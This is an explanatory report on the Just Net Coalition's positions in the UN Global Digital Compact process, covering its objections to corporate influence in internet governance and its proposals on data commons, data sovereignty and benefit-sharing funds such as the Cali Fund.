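# The Just Net Coalition and the UN Global Digital Compact

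## What is the Just Net Coalition, and how did it take part in the Compact negotiations?

The Just Net Coalition (JNC) is a global network of civil society groups and individuals that works for a just and equitable internet. It opposes control of the internet and data by large corporations and a few powerful governments. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that United Nations member states adopted in New York on 22 September 2024. It covers internet access, human rights online, data and artificial intelligence. JNC took part in the Compact process mainly as a member of a wider alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum (the Forum). IT for Change, an Indian organisation that belongs to both, usually spoke for the Forum.

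### The coalition and the Delhi Declaration

The Just Net Coalition (JNC) began at a civil society meeting in New Delhi on 14 and 15 February 2014. According to its *Who are we?* page, five organizations paid the meeting's $40,100 cost. The National Internet Exchange of India gave the most ($16,300), followed by the Web We Want Initiative ($12,000). According to the same undated page, the network now receives no funding and runs on voluntary work.

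Just Net Coalition's *JNC Members*, which is also undated, lists 41 organisations and 38 individual members. Eight of the organisations are Indian, more than from any other country. The others include the Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft and the feminist network Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN). In *Just Net Coalition*, IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru, calls itself a founding member.

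Every JNC member pledges agreement with the Delhi Declaration. The New Delhi meeting adopted a first version by acclamation, and JNC was still revising it weeks later when it sent its *Towards a Just and Equitable Internet for All* (2014) to NETmundial, an internet governance conference in Brazil. The final version has 23 principles in four groups. JNC set them out in its *Contribution to the 2017 Open Consultation of the ITU CWG-Internet* (2016), written for a UN telecommunications working group.

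The first group treats the internet as a global commons. Where a company's interest conflicts with the public interest, the public interest must prevail, and regulators must treat the service as a public utility. Email, web search and social networking should be available to everyone as public goods. The second group concerns the internet's architecture: open standards, net neutrality and a matching "platform neutrality" for the services built on top. It also requires personal data to belong to the individuals concerned and social data to the social groups concerned. The third group covers rights, including freedom from mass surveillance and the right to stay offline without losing access to public services.

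The fourth group, the most important for what came later, deals with who should govern. JNC wanted global internet governance anchored in the UN, with deep participation by non-governmental groups, which would have to disclose their funding, membership and decision-making methods. But it held that only "those who legitimately and directly represent people" should make public policy, and that participation must not become a route to "new forms of formal political power for corporate interests".

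### The older argument over who governs the internet

That last principle is one side of a dispute that dates from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The summit's texts still set the UN's basic terms for internet governance. One of them, the Tunis Agenda, contained both of the arrangements that people have argued about since, as JNC recalled in its *Contribution to the CSTD ten-year review of the implementation of WSIS outcomes*.

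The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that is open to anyone and cannot make binding decisions. The Tunis Agenda promised a process called enhanced cooperation so that governments could carry out their role in international internet policy. The Forum reads this as a promise of a mechanism separate from the IGF, which governments have never delivered. Many specialists in internet governance distrust the phrase. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), a commentary from a research group on the internet's naming system, describes their fear that it would be used to justify new intergovernmental bodies. It also quotes the internet governance veteran Markus Kummer, who says the term means "different things to different people".

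The two arrangements reflect two models of governance. Under multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in making policy; in its "equal footing" form, they all have the same standing. Under multilateral governance, only states decide, though they may consult others. JNC's declaration supports wide participation, including by non-governmental groups, but reserves decisions for public representatives, so it rejects equal footing.

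### From proposal to adoption, 2021–2024

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. According to the process history in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, he wanted it to set out shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future, and he imagined the UN, governments, companies and civil society preparing it together on a multistakeholder track.

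The UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future*, a resolution of 8 September 2022, left the decision to governments, which would agree the summit's main outcome, the Pact for the Future, by consensus in intergovernmental negotiations. The Compact later became an annex to that Pact. Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend the summit. Others, including companies, had to be on a list that went to member states for objections. The resolution gave neither group speaking time in the plenary, but both could take part in the parallel "interactive dialogues". It also encouraged them to join in the preparations, which is where the Forum did its work.

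The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden led the talks as co-facilitators from October 2022, and Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's in October 2023. The first stage was a written consultation, open to all until 30 April 2023. Komaitis (2024), in *The Global Digital Compact*, counted 178 submissions. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made submissions, as did governments, UN agencies and small advocacy groups. Eight thematic "deep-dives" ran from 27 March to 14 June 2023, and outsiders could follow and speak remotely.

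Guterres published his own proposals in May 2023 in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). They included a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the agreement, which was dropped during the negotiations. In September the co-facilitators summarised the consultations in an issues paper.

In 2024 the co-facilitators consulted governments and non-governmental groups on separate days. Governments met on 12 and 29 February, and the other groups met on 13 February and 1 March. The Zero Draft, the first full negotiating text, went out on 1 April, followed by Rev 1 in May and Rev 2 on 26 June. The official timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page lists further sessions for non-governmental groups on 24 April, 21 May and 21 June, each lasting two hours or less.

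On 12 July the co-facilitators sent Rev 3 to governments under a silence procedure. As ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, explained at the time, the text would stand if no state objected by 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. A state could "break the silence" to reopen a passage it disliked. More than ten did so, and DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), from the registry for German internet addresses, listed the European Union, the United States, Russia and the G77 group of developing countries among the objectors. Only the disputed passages went back to negotiation, and only member states could negotiate them.

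On 19 July, the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) criticised the UN for not publishing Rev 3, although it had published every earlier revision. The co-facilitators held one more open session on 22 August, at which speakers read two-minute statements on Rev 3. Six days later an unofficial copy of Rev 4 appeared, with the disputed language already reworked. The session let people register objections but left them little room to change the text.

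On 22 September, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact opposing UN intervention in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, according to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*.

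### How JNC's positions reached the UN

JNC's clearest link to the Compact negotiations is the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, sent to the written consultation in April 2023. JNC is one of the fifteen member bodies it lists, along with Oxfam International, the trade union federation Public Services International and SOMO, a research group that investigates multinational corporations. The members say they developed the text together over several months of discussion among themselves and with communities in the Global South. Six other organisations validated it. The members put the Delhi Declaration first in their list of earlier work, and their opening demand, that the Compact reject the "equal footing" model, repeats what JNC wrote in 2014.

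The two networks overlap. Five of the Forum's other fourteen members also appear on JNC's list: IT for Change, DAWN, the Latin American Information Agency (ALAI), ETC Group and Third World Network. Three of the eight people on JNC's steering committee come from those organisations. The JNC list is undated, so it is not proof of who was active in 2023. However, the IGF still listed JNC as a Forum member on its page for an October 2023 session, *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023).

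IT for Change serves as the Forum's secretariat. Its own record, IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum*, gives these interventions on the Compact and on the Pact for the Future, apart from the April 2023 submission:

| Date | Process | Occasion | Speaker or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2023 | Compact | Preliminary consultation | Speaker not named |
| 27 March 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on inclusion and connectivity | Speaker not named |
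| 13 April 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on internet governance | Amay Korjan |
| 24 April 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on data protection | Viraj Desai |
| 8 May 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on human rights online | Viraj Desai |
| 25 May 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on AI and emerging technologies | Input from Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| 14 June 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on the global digital commons | Viraj Desai |
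| 14 June 2023 | Compact | Deep-dive on the Sustainable Development Goals | Amay Korjan |
| 13 February 2024 | Compact | Virtual consultation with the co-facilitators | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| 21 February 2024 | Pact | Consultation on the Pact's zero draft | Shreeja Sen |
| 8 March 2024 | Compact | Proposed structure of the text | Written input |
| April 2024 | Compact | Zero Draft | Written text suggestions |
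| 21 May 2024 | Compact | Virtual consultation on Rev 1 | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| 30 May 2024 | Pact | Virtual meeting with the co-facilitators | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| July 2024 | Pact | Rev 2 of the Pact | Written input |
| 22 August 2024 | Compact | Virtual consultation on Rev 3 | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |

The Forum has a small secretariat, but it contributed to seven of the eight deep-dives, all but the one on digital trust and security, and to three of the six sessions that the UN held for non-governmental groups in 2024. Every speaker named in the record came from IT for Change, and often spoke for that organization as well as for the Forum.

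JNC and six other organisations, including IT for Change, ALAI and DAWN, founded the online magazine Bot Populi in 2018, according to the magazine's *About Us* page. Bot Populi later published the longest commentaries on the Compact from JNC's circle.

### What can be attributed to JNC

There is no known submission on the Compact from 2023 or 2024 in JNC's name alone. The UN's list of papers, *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, includes the Forum's submission and a separate one from IT for Change with the German foundation Friedrich Ebert Stiftung. Two other JNC members also filed papers: the Digital Empowerment Foundation, and the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, which filed jointly with the Bangladesh IGF. The list has no paper from JNC itself, and JNC's page about itself does not mention the Compact. There is a small chance that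 JNC responded through the consultation's web form, which took short answers that may not appear in the list.

This absence was a change for JNC, which had written in its own name to NETmundial, the ten-year review of WSIS and the telecommunications working group. As late as July 2021, it commented alone on a draft UN programme for the least developed countries (IT for Change, *Just Net Coalition's Comments and Suggestions to the Zero Draft*, 2021). Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why it stopped. One guess is that a volunteer network whose leading members were already working through a larger alliance had little reason to duplicate the effort.

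These texts represent JNC's positions to different degrees. The Delhi Declaration is JNC's own, and its members are bound by their pledge to it. The April 2023 submission belongs to the Forum, but JNC shares responsibility for it as a named member of the group that wrote it. JNC's connection to the later statements is less direct. In the 13 February 2024 statement published by the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024), the speaker introduced her remarks as coming from the Forum and IT for Change, without naming JNC. The published texts do not show whether each member approved each intervention, so the positions in these later statements are the Forum's, and are JNC's only where its own documents agree. Articles in Bot Populi represent the views of whoever signed them.

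By the end of 2024, three of JNC's listed members had endorsed the adopted Compact: the Digital Empowerment Foundation, the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, and Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria. The United Nations list of endorsers did not include JNC, the Forum or IT for Change. JNC's view cannot be inferred from its members' separate actions, and because endorsement was voluntary, an organisation's absence from the list does not mean it rejected the Compact.

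## Why did the coalition object to the role of corporations in UN digital policy?

JNC objected to companies helping to decide the public rules that would bind them, though it accepted that they could take part in discussion. In March 2021, two years before the Forum's submission on the Compact, it made this case at length in its campaign against a proposed UN body on digital policy.

### The 2021 open letter

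In his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Guterres proposed a "strategic and empowered" High Level Multistakeholder Body. It would be linked to the IGF, and governments, companies, civil society and technical experts would sit on it together. The Roadmap drew on the report of a panel he had appointed in 2018. IT for Change's Gurumurthy pointed out in *Anita Gurumurthy's Statement at IGF session* (2021) that the panel's co-chairs were Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the philanthropist Melinda French Gates.

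JNC and fifteen other organisations responded with an open letter, which Parminder Jeet Singh circulated on 5 March in *Big Tech governing Big Tech* (2021). Seven of the sixteen, including JNC, IT for Change and DAWN, later belonged to the Forum. The number of signatories soon passed 170, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*.

The signatories argued that Guterres had no mandate for such a body. They believed policy-making belonged to enhanced cooperation, which the General Assembly had called distinct from the IGF. A working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development had already rejected a larger policy role for the IGF. Two later groups, between 2014 and 2018, could not agree on how to carry out enhanced cooperation. The signatories wrote in the English text, published by Brave New Europe as *Civil Society Groups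 Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*, that the new body would fill the gap left by this failure. Their procedural objection was fair, although enhanced cooperation, the alternative they preferred, had been stalled since 2005.

It was less clear that the body would make policy at all. JNC set out its evidence that it would in an annex to the Spanish version, *Más de 170 entidades de la sociedad civil se oponen*. Under the Roadmap, the body would address urgent issues, coordinate follow-up to IGF discussions and pass the IGF's recommendations to bodies with the power to decide. JNC asked how the body could pass on recommendations when the IGF had no way of making any, and concluded that the body would end up shaping them itself. Since the UN had no other body dedicated to digital policy, JNC expected people to treat the results as global norms.

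The evidence on funding was weaker. The signatories wrote that the main proposal linked a seat on the body to financial support. JNC quoted a passage from a working group of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the IGF's yearly meeting, and took it as a sign of "pay to play". The working group had written only that some senior members would probably have more incentive to consider funding the IGF's secretariat, and had added that this was not a requirement.

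The signatories predicted that private money and equal seats for companies would lead to capture by "Big Tech", their term for the largest technology companies. They thought this was part of a wider pattern, citing a World Economic Forum proposal that consultation with companies and other groups should grow into joint decision-making, starting with problems that had an online side. They also cited COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme, and the UN Food Systems Summit as signs that this was already happening. But they accepted equal seats for companies on the MAG, because it only planned a programme.

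They asked Guterres to drop the body, to limit "digital cooperation" to practical programmes and policy dialogue, and to open a formal consultation on a democratic system of global digital governance. Some other civil society groups did not go that far and instead asked for structured consultation on the proposal, in a letter later that month published by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC).

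### The IGF Leadership Panel

Guterres went ahead with a more limited version, the IGF Leadership Panel. In November 2021, Singh, for IT for Change and JNC, and Milton Mueller, for the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, wrote to ask him to reverse the decision. They also urged civil society and technical groups not to nominate anyone (Parminder Jeet Singh, 2021, *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel*).

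Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who had served on the UN working group that proposed the IGF, replied that a boycott would weaken civil society. He wrote that governments were by then negotiating digital issues in more than a dozen bodies, and that their diplomats often had no idea what the IGF had discussed. He argued that the Panel would work like a "post office" between the IGF and those bodies, and that groups from the Global South should use it. In the same exchange, Singh agreed that the IGF had become "an insiders bubble" but did not accept that the Panel would fix this.

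Guterres appointed the first ten members of the Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel in August 2022. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*, he had set it up as a "strategic, empowered" body, almost the same wording that had alarmed JNC.

JNC's predictions have held up only in part. Companies have two of the ten appointed seats on the Panel, as many as governments, civil society and the technical community each have. The IGF lists the holders of the two company seats as the head of the Emirati telecoms group e& and a Mexican chief executive who chaired the International Chamber of Commerce. Neither comes from one of the big American platforms, although the Panel's chair, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, was a Google vice-president when Guterres appointed him. The Panel advises the IGF, promotes its work and helps raise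 money. It does not make policy, and the MAG still runs the annual programme.

JNC came closest to being right about funding. The IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) lists a $500,000 private donation for 2025 among the Panel's successes. Rosas (2025) reported in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* that in December 2025 governments made the IGF permanent and reaffirmed the multistakeholder approach. Four months later, according to the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), experts at a UN meeting suggested seeking more money from telecoms and technology companies. They also wanted the Panel to continue at least through 2026, with more members from the Global South.

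### The argument in the Compact process

In April 2023 the Global Digital Justice Forum applied the same reasoning to the Compact. It argued that companies have a conflict of interest because their pursuit of profit can clash with the public interest. Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, later made a legal version of this argument at an IGF session. He said that directors of listed companies have a duty to their shareholders, so they cannot be expected to put human rights first unless the law requires it. He cited a study of roughly 200 multinationals that had signed the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code for business, and said that 90% had violated human rights.

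A conflict of interest can justify disclosure rules and limits on who votes, but it does not by itself justify excluding companies from the discussions. Governments have conflicts of interest too, for instance when they write the rules on their own surveillance.

The Forum argued that putting companies on an equal footing with governments lets them act on this conflict by giving them a say over their own regulation. It cited the Leadership Panel, which it claimed had led to "Big Tech governing itself". That description fits the body JNC had feared in 2021 better than the advisory panel that Guterres set up.

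The Forum then relied on WSIS to show that governments have a distinct role, and the Tunis Agenda supports it on this point. The agenda's paragraph on enhanced cooperation uses the words "equal footing" for governments' standing towards one another, not for companies. The same paragraph excludes day-to-day technical matters from enhanced cooperation.

The Forum concluded that the Compact should reject equal footing and start a UN process to deliver enhanced cooperation. It wanted this process to lead to a mechanism for governments to make policy on the internet, platforms, data and AI, with "people-centered" participation. It also wanted binding international technical standards to replace some of the voluntary guidance from the UN's telecommunications agency. It wanted ICANN to give up its US incorporation for an international status like the Red Cross's.

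### The Kyoto session, October 2023

On 8 October 2023 the Forum presented its case at the IGF's annual meeting in Kyoto, in a three-hour session it organised with two other IGF groups. Speakers were asked to "build" the case for the Compact, "break" it and then "fix" it. Neither the IGF's official speaker list nor the transcript includes anyone speaking for JNC itself.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, described the Compact as a framework that governments would negotiate and others could help to shape. The process had "an intergovernmental bias", he said, according to the IGF's transcript. Kleinwächter said that everybody could say everything in the consultations so far, but he had no impression that their input affected governments. He asked whether outsiders would get into the negotiating rooms and be able to propose text. Gill did not guarantee this, but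 suggested more transparency in the room, lobbying of governments, and meetings with the co-facilitators between sessions.

Nandini Chami, the deputy director of IT for Change, spoke for the Forum as well as her own organisation. She focused on the Digital Cooperation Forum, the follow-up body in which Guterres wanted states, companies and civil society to review progress on the Compact. She said he had not specified each group's rights and duties, or how the non-governmental members would get their seats. She added that a quota for small firms and start-ups might not be enough to offset the large companies' power to set the agenda. She also asked how the new body would relate to the IGF, and whether it was meant to be the enhanced cooperation mechanism that governments had never set up. She argued that the new arrangements would consolidate corporate capture unless the UN separated the powers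 of states from those of other groups.

Chami had already asked Gill about enhanced cooperation. In reply, he listed newer problems, such as disinformation and AI, but did not say whether the Compact would revive enhanced cooperation. There is no evidence that negotiators later dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum because of her criticism.

Other speakers shared her worry about companies, but not all of them agreed with her remedy. Renata Avila, of the Open Knowledge Foundation, said that people keep insisting on inviting large technology companies to the table when in many countries "they own the table". Anriette Esterhuysen of APC wanted the UN to open participation to a much wider range of people, from community groups to environmental defenders. She also wanted a separate place for technical experts, who in her view often do not side with companies.

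Late in the session, one of the Compact's co-facilitators told the participants that they had produced too many ideas. He asked them to narrow these down and send them in writing so he could use them with member states.

### What the public wanted, on one survey

Dennis Redeker, a researcher at the University of Bremen, also presented a public opinion survey at the session. Between November 2022 and March 2023, he had asked about 17,500 people in 41 countries who should ideally have input into the Compact. According to the IGF's transcript, about 60% chose technical experts, 50% academics, 45% citizens, 40% civil society, 35% national governments and 20% businesses. Respondents also thought that businesses had more influence than they should.

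These results support the Forum's complaint about companies but not its solution. The Forum would give governments the final say, but only about a third of respondents wanted input from governments, and the most popular choice was the technical community. The question was also only about input, so the results do not show who people think should decide.

The survey's sample was also limited to Facebook and Instagram users, whom Redeker recruited through social media. It therefore excluded people who are offline, who have the most at stake in the Compact's promises on access. The finding of low enthusiasm for business influence is better evidence of the views of the two platforms' users than of world opinion.

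### The engineers' letter and the Forum's reply

In mid-2024, critics argued that the Compact gave governments too much power. On 1 July, 37 engineers and internet policy specialists wrote to Guterres and Gill. They included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Cerf, the chair of the Leadership Panel. All signed in a personal capacity, according to the copy on a mailing list, ICANN's *Open Letter from IETF Re* (2024).

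The signatories' argument started from the fact that the internet has no centre of control, because it is a network of separate networks, each run for its own reasons. Open, voluntary bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force developed its standards by consensus. The signatories feared that governments were trying to impose a hierarchy on technical matters, and wrote that some proposals for the Compact could be read as requiring "more centralized governance". They also complained that states were negotiating the text among themselves and gave others only weak ways to take part. They accepted that technical design alone cannot solve abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that governments have a role in dealing with abuses.

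The Global Digital Justice Forum replied on 15 August, calling the fear of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist". Under Rev 3, governments were to work with companies, civil society and technical experts "within their respective roles and responsibilities", and its proposals followed WSIS. The Forum argued that states also had a duty to guarantee people's access to digital life, because the market had failed to connect them. It described the "bottom-up" model that the engineers praised as an aspiration, since internet governance had never been fully inclusive or representative.

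The Forum overstated the number of people offline when it wrote that they were half the world. In Kyoto, Gill had put the number at 2.6 to 2.7 billion, or about a third. The Forum's reading of the draft was sounder, since nothing it cited from Rev 3 would have put governments in charge of technical standards. But in its own 2023 submission, the Forum had asked for binding standards agreed between states. If its reading is right, the engineers were wrong to see a takeover in the Compact, but some of the Forum's demands would have given them grounds for concern.

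The Forum defended the Compact even though it thought the text gave companies too much room and governments too few firm duties. The engineers were attacking the part the Forum valued most, a negotiation in which states accepted responsibility for digital policy. If governments had given in to the engineers, the text would probably have moved closer to the equal-footing model. The Forum admitted that the Compact "may not be the best we could get", and it agreed with the engineers that consultation should have been much deeper.

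### Would more state authority protect the public?

The most serious objection to the Forum's position is that governments can be as dangerous to internet users as companies are. Helani Galpaya, who heads the Asian research organisation LIRNEasia, argued this in Kyoto. Governments were promising to prevent the internet from fragmenting, and she asked who would hold the country with the world's largest firewall to account. Her own country had just produced an online safety bill that, she thought, only curbed speech the authorities disliked. She still wanted a working multilateral system with a large role for other groups, but doubted that the UN could discipline its own members.

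States can also exclude civil society, as they largely did in the final months of the Compact negotiations, so the Forum was defending a kind of process in which it had had little say.

In its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed combining state authority with legal limits. It asked for an independent national agency to review governments' orders to take down content, and for laws to protect digital publishers from political interference and surveillance. It also wanted a right to encryption, and asked the UN to treat compulsory general client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on a person's own device, as a disproportionate violation of privacy. It called for a "strong and central role" for civil society and social movements in making digital policy.

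These safeguards would help where courts and regulators are independent, but elsewhere they depend on the governments they are meant to restrain. In countries without an independent regulator, one proposal could even give the government a tool for censorship. The Forum wanted each national agency to build a public AI system for moderating content, using standards set through public debate, and wanted all public and private digital media services to use it.

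The Delhi Declaration says that only the people's legitimate representatives should make policy, but many governments at the UN do not meet that test, and a multilateral process still gives each of them a seat and a vote. JNC's objection that nobody elected companies applies to those governments too. The Forum would reply that citizens can at least try to hold a state to account, but have no such claim on a foreign company. That is a reason to prefer governments in general, though it is little help to people whose government censors them.

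By September 2024, a commentary in Bot Populi had made a more careful version of the argument. It attacked "laissez-faire multistakeholderism", the assumption that a public-interest agreement will emerge if everyone talks in the same room. It argued that a policy process needs rules for weighing competing interests, and that no single mix of state and non-state participation suits every issue. The commentary applied this argument to two new bodies in the Compact. The Compact did not explain how a working group on data governance would choose legitimate representatives, or how governments would use outside consultations when they set up a scientific panel on AI.

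This approach eases the tension between state authority and popular participation by allowing companies, communities and governments different roles on different questions. It also shows a gap in the Forum's reassurance to the engineers a month earlier, since the phrase "respective roles and responsibilities" settles little until somebody defines the roles. The Bot Populi article called for the Compact to set norms on which groups have a legitimate stake in each issue, but it did not say who should apply them. If governments do, they can exclude their critics, and if all the groups decide together, companies regain the influence that JNC has opposed since 2014.

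## What did it ask for on data, digital public goods and AI?

In its April 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked the UN system to agree on binding rules and raise money for poorer countries, and asked national governments to regulate companies and build public alternatives at home. Many of the Forum's ideas on data were already in the Just Net Coalition's *Digital justice manifesto*, a set of 16 principles launched in Berlin in November 2019.

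### Why consent and anonymisation fall short

Privacy laws often rely on consent, where a company asks people before using data about them, or anonymisation, where it removes whatever identifies them. The Forum argued that consent puts an unreasonable burden on individuals, who have to stay alert while companies use "dark patterns", designs that nudge them into agreeing.

The Forum's objection to anonymisation concerns group profiling. Suppose a lender strips the names from a million old loan records and finds that people with cheap phones in certain districts repay less often. A new applicant who fits the pattern gets worse terms, although the records contain nothing about her and nobody has identified anyone in them. Refusing consent would not have protected her, because the pattern came from other people's data. The Forum gave two examples: software that sorts welfare claimants and can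 deny them benefits they are entitled to, and credit scoring aimed at vulnerable customers.

The argument is sound, but the legal gap is narrower than the Forum suggested. When the lender applies the pattern to a particular applicant, it handles her personal data, so privacy and anti-discrimination laws can apply. These laws do much less to regulate the earlier steps, in which companies combine, sell and analyse anonymised records.

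The Forum asked governments to address these harms by aligning their laws with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. This is an odd choice, because the treaty covers only data about identifiable individuals, not truly anonymous data. The Forum also asked governments to limit profiling of welfare claimants to cases where it is necessary and proportionate, which fits the problem better.

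The Forum wanted a binding UN framework on digital human rights. It would include freedom from commercial surveillance, a right for communities to look after their own data, and "no-go areas" closed to data markets. JNC had made a similar proposal in 2019, writing that many kinds of data collection and automated analysis are undesirable whatever their benefits, and that others should go ahead slowly. Neither group listed the areas it would close. The Forum's clearest example was a ban on unaudited algorithms in schools.

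### Data as a commons

The Forum wanted governments to treat "networked data" as a commons, defining such data as the social knowledge that people continually create together through their dealings with one another and their surroundings. For a traffic map, for example, one driver's location is worth very little, but the locations of thousands of drivers show where the roads are blocked, and no single driver has an obvious claim to the result.

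A commons in this sense is a resource that a community manages under shared rules, so it is not open to everyone. The Just Net Coalition (JNC) had compared data to "common pool resources", which people can deplete through overuse, as they can a fishery. The comparison is weak because copying data does not use it up. JNC's better reason for limits was that unrestricted use can harm the people the data describes.

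The Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to make dominant platforms share the data they have accumulated, so that smaller competitors could use it. It also wanted competition law to separate the businesses that handle data from those that run marketplaces. The value gained from pooled data would go back to the communities the data came from.

Mandatory sharing conflicts with the Forum's argument about anonymisation. If anonymised records still allow group profiling, giving them to more companies makes more profiling possible. The Forum recognised this danger and asked for legal limits on sharing. It also wanted privacy regulators kept separate from the bodies that manage shared data, so that no agency would both promote the use of data and regulate it. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would not determine which data is safe to share.

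It is also unclear who would speak for a data community. JNC's examples in the Manifesto were drivers on a taxi platform, traders on a shopping site and farmers on an agricultural one. These groups would have economic rights over the data they contribute and seats on the platform's board, or they could pool their data in a cooperative. This could work for drivers, who can elect representatives. But taxi data also describes passengers, who may want the company to delete records that the drivers want to sell. The Forum's wider formula, which covers communities "from whose interactions or territories" the data came, gives no way to choose between drivers and passengers.

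### National control of data flows

The Forum said that every state should be free to make its own rules on data, including data that leaves the country. It argued that unrestricted data flows let a few companies in rich countries take data from poorer countries. It also asked that the UN convention on the right to development, then under negotiation, treat a breach of people's data sovereignty as a violation of that right.

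JNC's Manifesto had called for data to stay under the primary jurisdiction of its country of origin wherever a company stored it, and for countries to keep much of their important data at home. In its July 2021 comments on a UN programme for the least developed countries, Just Net Coalition (2021) criticised the "finders-keepers logic" by which whoever collects data keeps it. It quoted a warning from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that such countries could end up exporting raw data and importing the products made from it.

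JNC wanted an international agreement by 2025 that respected national data sovereignty. It also wanted the UN programme to reject the e-commerce talks among some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It argued that trade agreements typically let states restrict data flows to protect privacy but not to build up their own industries.

The most serious objection is that governments could use this control for surveillance, since police can more easily obtain data held inside the country. JNC wanted constitutional protection against abuse by states as well as companies, and wrote in 2021 that state control over data flows must stay within "the right and duty of development". This limit is weak if each government decides what counts as development. The right to encryption in the Forum's submission would protect private messages better, but it would do little for the bank, travel and shopping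 records that companies must be able to read.

Restricting data flows also has economic costs. A country that requires local storage must build data centres or pay foreign companies to build them, and its small businesses may lose access to cheaper services abroad. JNC accepted in the Manifesto that decentralising digital systems could bring "some degree of immediate loss of efficiency", but expected decentralised systems to be more productive in the long run. It gave no estimate for either effect. The costs would probably be heaviest for the small, poor countries JNC most wanted to help, although its proposal for regional agreements on shared data spaces could reduce them.

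### The free-riding problem

Digital public goods are open software, data, AI models, standards and content that anyone can use for public benefit, but not everyone has the same means to use them. If a UN agency publishes a large set of health data, a rural clinic and a global technology company can both download it, but only the company has the computers and engineers to turn it into a product. It can then sell the product to the clinic without having contributed to the cost of the data.

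The Global Digital Justice Forum called this free-riding and saw a risk that it would happen with the health and food data UN bodies were creating. The company's use leaves the original data intact, so the problem is mainly unfairness. It becomes more serious when the company adds its own data and keeps the improved version private.

The Forum proposed that the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that keeps a registry of digital public goods, require human rights assessments and gender audits before listing a project. These checks could keep harmful projects off the registry, but they would not stop a large company from profiting from the harmless ones.

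The Forum's main answer to free-riding was a UN mechanism for sharing the benefits of global data public goods, modelled on the Nagoya Protocol. Under this protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a company that wants a plant sample from another country generally needs that country's consent, and the two agree on what the company will give in return. The Forum did not explain how its own mechanism would work.

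### A test case: genetic sequence data

Genetic data shows what such a system might look like. Scientists can post an organism's genetic code in an online database, and a company can then use it to develop a medicine or a crop without handling the organism. Many of the organisms come from countries rich in wildlife, where Indigenous peoples and other local communities have protected them for generations. In *CBD COP17*, John and Chandrashekar (2026) reported an analysis by Third World Network, a member of both JNC and the Forum. It found that institutions in developed countries largely control the major databases and that users can download sequences anonymously. The countries of origin therefore often have no chance to ask for anything in return.

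The Nagoya model is hard to apply here because it depends on countries being able to refuse access. In November 2024, governments adopted a different design in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). The databases stay open, and companies that profit from sequence data "should" pay into a shared pool, the Cali Fund. The Forum cannot take credit, because governments had already agreed on a global fund in December 2022.

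The request applies to companies that use the data, directly or indirectly, and pass two of three size thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. Public databases and universities are not expected to pay. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law allows.

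The fund has raised hardly any money. It received $1,000 in 2025, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) that the total had reached $7,085, from three companies, by 20 October 2026. The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year as a possibility. A drug company with revenue of $10 billion would owe $10 million a year at the suggested rate, about 1,400 times what the fund had raised.

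The main reason is that payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not, so a fund meant to deal with free-riding is itself open to it. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money and to be assured that they will not have to pay again under national laws. The drug industry's international federation told AFP that the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to find medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, reported that the federation had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

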